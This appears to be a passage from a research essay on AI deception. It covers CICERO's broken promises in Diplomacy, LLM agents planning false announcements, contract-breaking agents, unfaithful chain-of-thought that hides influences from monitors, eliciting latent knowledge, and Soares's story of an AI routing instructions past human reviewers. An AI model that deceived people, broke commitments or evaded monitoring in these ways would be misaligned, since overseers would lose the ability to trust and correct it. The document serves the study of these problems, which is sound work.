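AlphaStar's feints in StarCraft II, which Park and colleagues cite as deception, probably have a similar origin. Brown and Sandholm list StarCraft II among the games in which programs became strong through self-play. When an opponent moves his army to meet a feint, the real attack is more likely to succeed, so training against such opponents rewards feints even if no one asked for them.

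### When the planner's score depends on beliefs

The scores these planners use all depend on what observers believe. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) formalise this in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*. An ordinary planner has a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which depends on the state *s* and the action *a*. An observer-aware planner has a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*), which also depends on *b*, the belief that the planner assumes the observer holds. The agent's behaviour becomes clear if the reward favours belief in its true goal, and deceptive if the reward favours belief in a false one.

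Cao and colleagues use a reward of this type. Their planner receives the value of reaching its destination multiplied by 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the observer assigned to that destination. If arriving is worth 10, the planner receives 1 when *P* is 0.9 and 8 when *P* is 0.2.

Pluribus's score has no term for its opponents' beliefs, only the chips it wins. But those chips depend on whether opponents fold, which depends on what they infer from its bets. When it trains against opponents who draw inferences, its score therefore depends indirectly on their beliefs. The same can be true of a planner that predicts people's reactions from data. If a van's planner is rewarded only for arriving without a robbery, and its model predicts that robbers wait where they expect the van, misleading routes will score better.

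Reading the reward formula is therefore not enough to rule out that a planner chooses actions for their effect on observers. One can instead retrain or rerun the planner with observers who cannot see the agent's actions, keeping everything else the same. The poker program, for example, would stop bluffing if its opponent could not tell a bet from a check, because a bluff could no longer make the opponent fold. Any action that changes in this test was chosen at least partly for its effect on observers, although that effect may have been to inform them rather than mislead them.

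### Planners that ignore observers

The pathfinding algorithm A* doesn't model an observer and isn't trained against one, but 40% of its routes in Masters and Sardina's test were deceptive at the halfway stage, because the shortest route to one place often looks like the shortest route to another. An observer could be as wrong about these routes as about routes planned to deceive.

But A* would take the same route if nobody were watching. Its misleading steps result from the layout of the map, and they do not become more common when the agent has more to gain from them. By the last stage, only 12% of its routes were still deceptive, compared with 100% for the planner that excluded revealing steps. A planner like A* doesn't intend to mislead in the sense that Sahbane and colleagues use. Its maker can fairly say that it does not select actions for the false beliefs they cause, but not that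 it never misleads.

It can matter when a planner's actions mislead someone by accident. Miura and Zilberstein describe a self-driving car that saves time by approaching a crosswalk at high speed and braking late. The car will stop, but a pedestrian may reasonably think it won't. If the planner took the pedestrian's view into account, the car could slow down earlier to show that it will stop.

Legible planning chooses actions that make the agent's goal easy to recognize, usually with some loss of efficiency. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) compared the clearest of up to 200 plans with the most efficient plan in nine kinds of task. In a logistics task, the clearest plans scored about three times as high for legibility as the most efficient ones but were also about three times as long. With a small penalty for length, the plans were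 17% longer and scored 43% higher. In an intrusion-detection task, no plan was clearer than the most efficient one when the observer could see everything.

Legible planning also gives the planner a model of what the observer will believe, which it didn't have before. Persiani and Hellström argue that this model must represent what the observer believes about the agent, which may be wrong. In their example, a rescue robot has to allow for a commander who doesn't know about the obstacles in its way. A planner could also use a model that good to mislead the commander.

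*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose user gives each observer a number from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly. The planner then looks for a path that is clear to the friendly observers and unclear or misleading to the hostile ones. The paper defines legibility and illegibility so that their scores always add up to 1, which means that maximizing one minimizes the other. Anyone who inspects such a planner has to check the numbers its user entered as well as the code, because if an observer's number is changed from 1 to −1, the planner tries to keep the truth from that observer instead of informing him.

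## When the plan changes after the message

Suppose England tells France, "My fleet will stay in London", and means it. A minute later Germany offers to help against France, and England orders the fleet into the English Channel. England didn't lie, but France now has a false belief about where the fleet will be. This is a broken commitment, which means failing to do what one said one would do, whatever the reason. An architectural constraint that ties an agent's messages to its plan does not prevent this, because it compares the two only when the agent writes the message.

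### A plan that lasts until the next message

CICERO recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the moves in its latest intent. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent and received 292 messages in an average game. Games lasted at most eight years, with two rounds of negotiation in each, so an average round had about 18 messages, any of which could change the plan.

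The definition of an intent did not cover such changes. A message's intent was the set of actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take "if no further dialogue occurs after the message is received", but usually there was further dialogue. When CICERO wrote "I'll support you", the message described what it would do if everyone stopped talking at that point, but the player reading it would naturally take it to describe the orders CICERO was going to submit.

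The definition suited labelling human messages because players often changed their plans after writing, and when they did, their final orders were a poor guide to what they had meant. But the labels contained no information about how long a plan was likely to last.

Replanning also made CICERO a better partner. In one test position, CICERO, playing France, asked England whether they should call off a fight. When England agreed to leave the English Channel, CICERO withdrew its fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO attacked Edinburgh instead. When England asked France to give up two exposed positions in return, CICERO withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they were.

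Few people would call an agent deceptive if it offered peace and kept fighting after a hostile reply. An agent that offers peace and then attacks because the other side accepted is more troubling.

### The dispute over Game 438141

Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's makers, wrote in 2022 that it would "never intentionally backstab". He explained that its messages matched what it planned at the time, but that it sometimes changed its mind. In their survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues reply with messages from Game 438141, in which CICERO played France and won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They describe the following order of events:

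1. CICERO and Germany decided to invade the North Sea, at England's expense.
2. CICERO told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In their view, a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO planned with Germany to betray England before it made the alliance with England.

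The order does rule out the simplest innocent account, in which CICERO allied with England in good faith and Germany later persuaded it to switch sides. It doesn't rule out that CICERO changed its plan twice, from backing Germany to backing England and back. Two reversals within a few messages would be hard to believe of a person, but they are easier to believe of a program that replans after every message and has no reason to stick to its previous plan. On this account, each message could have matched CICERO's intent at the time.

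The language model may instead have contradicted an intent that was hostile to England, and the mismatch filter may have missed it. Or the promise may have had no plan behind it. Orders are simultaneous, so France can't wait to see whether someone invades before it sends help. A promise to defend England "if anyone invades" therefore means either ordering support now or acting on a later turn, which CICERO's planner had not planned for.

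Nothing in CICERO's design could plan far enough ahead for it to make the alliance in order to break it, which is what the word "premeditated" suggests. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and did not model how dialogue would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. But CICERO could still exploit England's trust in a promise, even if the promise had been sincere and CICERO hadn't planned to create a false belief. It predicted each player's orders from its own conversation with that player, so England would look like an easier target once reassured. When CICERO was coordinating an attack with an ally, its predictions also accounted for the victim not knowing about the attack.

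Lewis's statement is also weaker than it sounds. Backstabbing ordinarily means attacking someone who trusts you, even if the attacker meant every earlier promise. CICERO's planner chose its attacks because they scored well, so they were as intentional as anything else it did. The design was only supposed to prevent promises that were already false when CICERO made them.

Park and colleagues require more than that: a commitment must be honest when the agent makes it, and the agent must then keep it. In their second example from the same game, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England together. The agreement with England fails their test even if CICERO intended to respect the zone when it agreed to it.

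Requiring an agent to keep every commitment is too strict a test for deception. The purchasing agent that dropped its order for 200 chairs deceived the supplier by not telling it. If the agent had told the supplier at once, it would still have broken a commitment, but the supplier would no longer have believed anything false. CICERO resembles the silent agent, since Park and colleagues mention no warning to England.

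CICERO sometimes explained itself afterwards. When the player controlling Russia asked why it had broken a non-aggression agreement, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. This could be true, because the planner predicted other players' moves. But an intent contains orders without the reasons for them, so the language model had to supply the reason itself. This makes the answer poor evidence for or against the claim that CICERO deceived people.

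Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, classify CICERO as deceptive on grounds that do not depend on the order of its messages. They apply the same three conditions as Sahbane and colleagues and point to the value filter, which can hide a hostile plan that never changes. A change of mind cannot explain that concealment. CICERO also hid from its opponents that it was a program, which they count as deception too.

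They identify the right component but overstate its reliability. The filter seldom operated and removed only the lowest-scoring candidates, so it made concealment more likely but didn't ensure it. Their argument also can't establish what happened in Game 438141, because nobody outside Meta knows which candidates the filter received. Starace and colleagues place CICERO at level 2, moderate risk, on their four-level scale for research on deceptive AI, because the harm ended with each game but the method could be used in other conversations. They add that a review before the project began would not have flagged it, since its makers neither intended nor expected deception.

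### What a log could settle

A log of CICERO's intents would resolve much of this dispute. The most important entry is the set of orders that CICERO planned for itself when it promised to defend England:

| Planned orders at the time of the promise | What follows |
|---|---|
| Support for England | The promise matched the plan, and CICERO then changed the plan |
| Help for Germany's attack | The promise contradicted the plan, and the mismatch filter missed it |
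| Neither, because the promise was about a later turn | The planner had no plan that could make the promise true or false |
| Support for England on one machine, help for Germany on another | CICERO had two plans at once |

If the plan was hostile, the log should also include the candidate messages and their scores. If the value filter removed more candid messages and kept the promise, CICERO chose its words partly for their effect on England. If the filter did not run, the false promise looks more like an error by the language model.

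Even a complete log would record only what CICERO planned, but the dispute is partly about what it would have done if England had answered differently. To find out, researchers could restart the program just after the promise, give it different replies from England, and count how often it attacks. If it attacked almost every time, England could never have relied on the promise, whatever plan the log listed.

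*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that write out their reasoning. It estimates, at each sentence of the reasoning, how likely the model is to end up deceiving. The models played games in which deception was useful but nobody had asked for it. The estimate often stayed level for a long stretch and then jumped at a particular sentence. The paper treats a rise of more than 30 percentage points as the point where the model commits to deceiving. A change of mind is a plausible explanation for a broken promise if the model made the promise before that point, but not if it made it afterward.

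### "I will hold"

An agent can pass every check on its messages and still break most of its promises. Suppose it tells a neighbour "I will hold", meaning it won't attack. It gains 1 point for holding and 2 for attacking an unguarded region, but loses 2 for attacking a guarded one. The neighbour's reply is trusting 70% of the time and wary the other 30%, and a neighbour who sounds trusting is much more likely to leave the region unguarded.

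| What the agent knows | Chance that the region is unguarded | Expected result of attacking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply yet | 59% | 0.59 × 2 − 0.41 × 2 = 0.36 | Hold |
| The reply is trusting | 80% | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | Attack |
| The reply is wary | 10% | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6 | Hold |

The 59% figure is the weighted average of the other two, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%. Before the reply, holding is the best plan, so "I will hold" accurately reports the agent's plan. Of 100 such messages, all match the plan when the agent sends them, but the agent keeps only 30 of the promises.

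The agent keeps its word only to the 30 neighbours who didn't trust it, and attacks every neighbour who did. A neighbour who knew only that the agent keeps 30% of its promises would therefore still overestimate the chance that it keeps a promise to someone who relies on it.

The agent could have predicted this from its own model, which contains the chance of each reply and the best action after each one. Together, these give a 70% chance of attacking. But a planner that looks only for the best current action never calculates this. The agent's real policy is to attack anyone whose reply sounds trusting, while in its message it described what it would do if no reply came.

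Whether this agent deceives under the three conditions depends on why it sends the message. It intends the neighbour's false belief if it says "I will hold" because this produces more trusting replies than silence would, but not if it announces its current plan every time, regardless of the consequences. In both cases the log shows "hold" next to the same message. As with the poker program, an evaluator could rerun the agent with a neighbour who ignores messages. An agent that sends the message for its effect would then have no reason to send it.

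CICERO had most of the parts it needed to forecast its own changes of plan. Its language model had learned from messages by players of every power, so it could have generated possible replies from England, and the planner could have replanned after each one. That would have taken a lot of computing in a five-minute round, and Bakhtin and colleagues had ruled out simulating conversations during training because it took too much computing. Checking for changes afterwards would take less. Anyone with the logs could count how often the orders CICERO planned when it sent a message differed from the orders it submitted, and how often the difference hurt the recipient.

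### Whether language-model agents plan to break their word

Premeditation is easier to study in agents that write down their plans. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan, including what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, read everyone else's, and chose their actions.

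Shi and colleagues count a broken announcement as premeditated if it already differed from the private plan. It is impulsive if the agent announced what it had planned and then did something else. The table shows the premeditated share of broken announcements in groups where all five agents used the same model, calculated from the study's results:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
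|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| El Farol Bar | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 54% | 89% | 28% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4% | 44% | 87% |
| Public Goods | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Weakest Link | 76% | None broken | 75% |

Overall, about 79% of the broken announcements were premeditated. The rules of the games explain some of the variation between games. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.2, so the expensive dish is better by 3.8 whatever the others do. The other diners' announcements give an agent no selfish reason to change its plan, which helps explain why nearly all the broken announcements in this game were planned.

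In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 points if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, volunteers get 0 and the others get 1. An agent that honestly announced it would volunteer therefore has a reason to withdraw when it hears someone else offer. GPT-5.2 broke its word in this way in 28% of its decisions, and it had almost never planned to do so when it made the announcement. These changes of mind still did harm, because several agents could withdraw at once and leave nobody volunteering. The GPT-5.2 agents lost an average of 0.73 points per round, though each could have got 0 by volunteering.

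An agent can plan to break an announcement without planning to exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. As a result, all five earned almost 3 points each per round, compared with 2 for the GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered the expensive dish.

These shares depend on what the agents wrote, and Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The instructions may also have encouraged premeditation, because agents were told to maximize their own outcome and were asked separately what they would do and what they would say. Each agent then saw its plan again before it announced and before it acted, which probably made it more likely to follow through. The experiment is good evidence that language-model agents can plan a false announcement without being told to, but the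 shares are weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

A lie is harder to tell from a change of mind when a study has no record of the agent's private plan. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) counts any mismatch between an agent's declared next move and its actual one as dishonest, so an agent that reconsidered would count as a liar. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion to the study by Shi and colleagues, scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Reasoning that used a neutral phrase such as "changing mind" got 3 points out of 5, and reasoning with a word such as "lie" or "betray" got 4. The scores measure how openly a model describes what it is doing, but they can't show that the model planned the false announcement, because the researchers had assigned the announcements.

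### Reporting a forecast

One remedy is for the agent to report what it will probably end up doing instead of what it plans now. The agent that says "I will hold" would have to disclose a 70% risk of attack. But disclosing the risk changes it, because fewer neighbours will trust an agent that does so.

Suppose that the agent announces a risk *f*, and that the chance of a trusting reply is then 0.7 × (1 − *f*). If the agent announces 70%, only 21% of replies are trusting, so it attacks 21% of the time and the forecast is wrong. Since the agent attacks after every trusting reply, the forecast is correct only if

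*f* = 0.7 × (1 − *f*)

This gives *f* = 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%. The agent therefore needs a model of how people respond to its forecasts, and the same model could help it mislead them.

An agent that competes with the receiver also has reason not to send a forecast like this, and a filter like CICERO's would tend to remove it. Such forecasts are more practical when the two sides mostly want the same thing. For example, a purchasing agent could write, "We plan to order 200 chairs on Friday, but we cancel about one such order in ten." The supplier could then decide how many chairs to reserve.

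The receiver also has to know whether an announcement is a forecast, a current plan or a promise. Shi and colleagues found that Llama agents treated other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude agents did not. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, then paid its share of their expensive ones. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcements.

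### Announcing a change

An agent could instead be allowed to change its plan as long as it tells the receivers. It would keep a list of what it has told each receiver about its own actions and compare the list with its plan each time it recalculates. If they no longer matched, it would have to send a correction or return to the old plan.

In the "I will hold" example, the agent would have to answer a trusting reply with "I now plan to attack." The neighbour would then guard the region. If that lowered the chance of finding it unguarded from 80% to 10%, attacking would be worth −1.6, which is worse than holding. A planner that took the correction into account would therefore hold, as it had promised.

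The purchasing agent that received a better offer would still switch suppliers, because the offer is just as good after the first supplier hears about it. The rule therefore discourages changes that benefit the agent only while the receiver is unaware of them, and allows most others.

Sending a correction works only if the receiver has time to respond. If an agent replans one second before the deadline, nobody can use its correction. A developer would therefore have to set a cutoff after which the agent cannot change any action it has announced, early enough that others can still react to a correction sent just before it.

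CICERO had no such rule. The model that decided when to write did not receive the intent as input, so a switch from helping England to attacking it could not trigger a message to England. If CICERO wrote to England anyway, the value filter made an honest correction less likely to get through, because England would defend itself if warned.

### Binding agreements and punishment

A developer can also prevent the planner from breaking a commitment. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) describes Diplomacy agents that make contracts with each other instead of chatting. A contract specifies which actions each of the two players may take on the next turn. Once both agree, each agent sets the probability of every other action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose an agent would have held 30% of the time, supported its partner 20% and attacked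 50%. If the contract forbids attacking, it now holds 60% of the time and supports its partner 40%.

A binding contract is an architectural constraint on an agent's actions. Once the agent has said "I will hold," it cannot make any other move, so the promise is reliable whatever the planner learns later in the turn. Agents whose contracts fixed both players' exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. A simpler contract, in which both sides agreed not to attack each other, gave an advantage of up to 56%.

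The constraint protects an agent's partners but not the agent itself. Kramár and colleagues added agents that accepted contracts but were free to break them. One kind forgot each contract before choosing its move. It did not plan to betray anyone, yet it still clearly outperformed the agents that kept their contracts. A more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would comply and looked for the best response, which could be an attack. These agents won two to three times as often as those that kept their contracts.

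Kramár and colleagues then tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game. Others punished the contract-breaker by maximizing their own chance of winning minus its chance. Refusing to deal reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and punishment reduced it further. When most players were punishers, agents that broke contracts whenever it seemed to benefit them won less often than the punishers.

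An agent can adapt to punishment, however. Kramár and colleagues tuned a contract-breaker to play against six punishers. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the punishers had become too weak to retaliate. It honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than the punishers. In games where it broke a contract, it did so late and won more than half the time.

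Keeping most promises is therefore compatible with a policy of breaking the ones that matter most. This agent had no plan to break any particular contract when it agreed, so a log would show nearly all of its agreements as sincere. The betrayal was in its rule for changing the plan, as with the agent that says "I will hold". Someone inspecting such an agent has to look for both its current plan and the conditions under which it would change that plan.

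An agent that punishes a contract-breaker by trying to weaken it also lowers its own chances in the game, and this loss grows with the number of contract-breakers. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is not completely stable, because its members can gain a little by not punishing or by breaking contracts themselves. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a record of each agent's reputation, might help.

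Contracts of this kind are also much narrower than conversation. A program can check whether an order violates a contract because the contract lists the orders allowed for one turn. Someone would first have to translate CICERO's promise to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea into such a list, and the agent would be bound only by what the list included.

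## When the reported plan is not the one that drives the agent

CICERO submitted the orders in its latest intent, so a log of its intents would be worth reading to see what it was about to do. In many agents, the reported plan, which the agent's messages or written reasoning describe, can differ from the operative plan, which is whatever inside the agent determines its actions. Every message may then match the logged plan while something else determines what the agent does.

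The reported plan can differ from the one that drives the agent because the record contains a mistake or a guess, because the network that acts also writes the plan, or because the planner's considerations never take a form that people can read.

### Records that contain guesses

Suppose a company lets an agent approve new hires as long as the company has cash for at least six months. It has 800,000 euros and spends 200,000 a month, so its cash will last four months. The language model that prepares the figures subtracts a forecast 100,000 a month in income from new customers from the spending and enters eight months in the record. The agent approves a hire and writes, "We have cash for eight months, so this hire is within the rule." The message matches the record, and the record led to the approval, but the reader mistakes a hopeful forecast for a fact about the bank account.

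Haryanto proposes a design for such cases in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper from an AAAI 2026 workshop. The design separates grounded evidence, which comes directly from a source such as the company's accounts, from synthesized evidence, such as summaries and predictions. Each conclusion links to the facts behind it, and if a fact changes, the system marks the conclusion as stale and blocks actions that depend on it. A simple program checks fixed rules like the six-month limit, and a second language model checks instructions that require judgement, such as "do not use optimistic forecasts when runway is marginal" (runway is the time until the cash runs out).

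The links would show that the eight months depend on a forecast, but not whether the forecast is reasonable. Haryanto accepts that falsified evidence would pass every check. The design is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

The problem is worse if the planner can influence the forecast. If it earns reward for filling posts, it may learn to pick whichever forecast gives at least six months. Its message then presents the eight-month forecast as the reason for the hire, even though the planner picked that forecast to justify hiring. An evaluator could check for this by requesting a forecast from the same sales data with no hire pending and seeing whether the number changes.

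### Plans written by the network that acts

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, but it may be an incomplete record of the plan. The network chooses the action itself, rather than handing the text to a separate program to carry out. It processes the text together with the user's request, the results from its tools and whatever it learned in training, any of which can affect the action without appearing in the text.

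Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write something to compute the answer, even though the words do not reflect the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

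The usual test for after-the-fact justification plants a hint:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to D, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When further training by trial and error led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

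Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the percentages depend a good deal on the scoring.

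Agents get much of their information from tools, so hints in the user's message are not the main concern. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of a preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The test was stricter than Young's because the model's reasoning had to include a decision to tailor the answer, not just a mention of the preference.

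The share of answers that follow the preference without any record of that decision is

(share that follow it) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, or when they had to infer it, than when it came in the user's message, even though the tool used identical wording. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Coincidence may explain part of the gap. There were only two sides to take, so some answers would have matched the preference anyway. If models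 pay less attention to tool results, more of the matches there are accidental, and they involve no decision to follow the preference that a model could have recorded.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

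(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 78% therefore scores 0.08 / 0.30, or 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and the models' own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle in its explanation was not what drove the two decisions.

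*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also notes some evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, though models sometimes go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. This evidence is less reassuring as models need written reasoning less. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its new model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and Davies and Bearman add that it can do many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that there was no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

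Even when the written reasoning does drive the answer, the agent's later account of it may be false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted passages into models' reasoning, such as one saying to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models' explanations did not acknowledge this. In this case, a log of the reasoning would be more reliable than asking the agent.

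### Words that understate the action

An agent's message and its action can also come from the same computation without either depending on the other. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all running on the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At regular reviews, the manager produced a single output that included a message to each trader and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. The founder had instructions to apply one of five levels of pressure. At the upper three, a trader's performance affected his capital.

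Only 0.3% of the manager's 1,140 messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away, and the rate stayed below 1% at every level of pressure. But the average gap between the traders' allocations rose from 0.55 without consequences to 0.85 with them, so an average split of about 1.28 to 0.72 became 1.43 to 0.57.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as understatement, not deception. In the 224 reviews where both the tone and the change in capital had a clear direction, the two agreed more often than chance would predict, although 66 of the 195 traders' reviews that contained praise came with a cut in capital. A supervisor who looks for threats in the messages may overlook large differences in money.

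The result is suggestive but limited. The experiment used a list of phrases to identify threats, and nobody systematically checked the list against human judgement. Excluding one level of pressure also reduces the increase in the gap from 0.30 to 0.18. And the experiment did not test whether the manager chose its wording to influence the traders, which it would have to do to meet the three conditions for deception.

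This kind of understatement is easy to prevent because the allocation is already a number. A program could add a line such as "Your capital falls from 1.0 to 0.6" to every review, however friendly the rest is.

### Plans that no record contains

Some planners are neural networks that choose actions without writing anything down. Developers can train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the planner has computed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the difficulty with this approach "eliciting latent knowledge" in a report of the same name.

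ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a network that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The network has to account for the tampering to predict correctly what the cameras will show, but people cannot see it in the footage.

Suppose the cameras watch a diamond, and developers train the reporter on questions whose answers people can check. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two methods the reporter might learn. One is direct translation, which converts the network's internal state into an answer about the diamond. The other is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

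| What happens | Direct translation | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it, and a tampered camera still shows it | "Gone" | "Safe" |

People can label only the first two situations correctly, so both reporters score perfectly in training, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. If imitating a person's conclusions is easier than translating the state of a very different network, training may even favour the simulator. The simulator has no goal, and its reports never conflict with evidence people can see, but it misleads them in the cases where they need its help.

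One idea in ARC's competition for solutions was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the network's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would vary with the state without conveying what the state contains. Training might not produce such a reporter, but the reward would not prevent it, and someone who claims that an agent *cannot* mislead has to rule it out.

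A message derived from an agent's state therefore guarantees less when that state is a pattern of numbers in a network. People can read "412 of 415" directly in the backup program's log, but they need a translator to read a network's state, and they can test that translator only on questions they can answer without it.

### Misleading without a deceptive part

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares considers an AI whose developers can read its thoughts and have trained it to break off any thought that leads towards deception. He argues that it could still end up deceiving them, because it is a fact about the world that deceiving them would help, and a good general problem-solver exploits useful facts by whatever route it finds.

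He illustrates this with an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory:

1. The AI finds that longer instructions lead to longer delays. The cause is that people review them, but its training stops it from thinking about that.
2. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that a very long set of instructions would lock up the laboratory for 200 years, so it treats the delays as a serious problem.
3. It starts to work out which instructions cause delays, but the work keeps stalling as it gets close to the subject of the reviewers.
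4. A monitoring process notices the stalled work and restates the problem as an abstract graph, a method that has served well for strategy games and network routing. The blocks on deceptive thoughts have never operated on such graphs.
5. A search of the graph finds a solution: wait for a certain weekday, and send a dozen or so small requests first.

The solution gets the instructions past the reviewers, yet each step is ordinary, useful problem-solving. Training the AI not to restate problems or look for patterns in delays would severely impair its ability to solve problems.

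Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, but a milder case actually occurred with CICERO. Its value filter tended to hide planned attacks from their victims. No part of the program contained a thought about hiding anything, so a search for such thoughts would have found none.

One reply is that safeguards can monitor results instead of thoughts. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes an experiment from 2000 in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards, though they could not have intended to fool him. According to the same essay, Ofria finally succeeded by detecting the unwanted result as it began and stopping it there. This remedy works,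 but only for results that someone has thought of and can measure. For it to work in Soares's story, the operators would have to notice that they had become less careful.

Others reply that imperfect detectors can still be useful, since researchers can sometimes tell from a network's internals that it represents one thing and states another. This works against an ordinary lie, but the AI in the story never represents a falsehood that it plans to tell, so a lie detector may have nothing to find. A more ambitious reply is that training might produce an AI that pursues candour as a goal of its own, and so uses its general problem-solving to find and correct its operators' mistakes. Whether training can do this reliably is an open question.

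Soares thinks developers can solve the problem either by building an AI for which deceiving people really does not help or by making sure that the AI never combines its abilities in a way that exploits deception. He thinks the second approach is possible in principle but requires far more understanding of an AI's internal workings than its advocates assume.

### Reading plans from activations

Researchers often use probes to try to gain that understanding. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to detect from these activations whether, for example, the network is about to deceive someone.

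Probes can in principle detect deception that no transcript reveals. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers asked a model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always answered the same way, treating that answer as the model's belief. They then used a hint to push the model to a different answer. The transcript alone does not show whether the new answer is sincere, but probes detected this kind of deception effectively.

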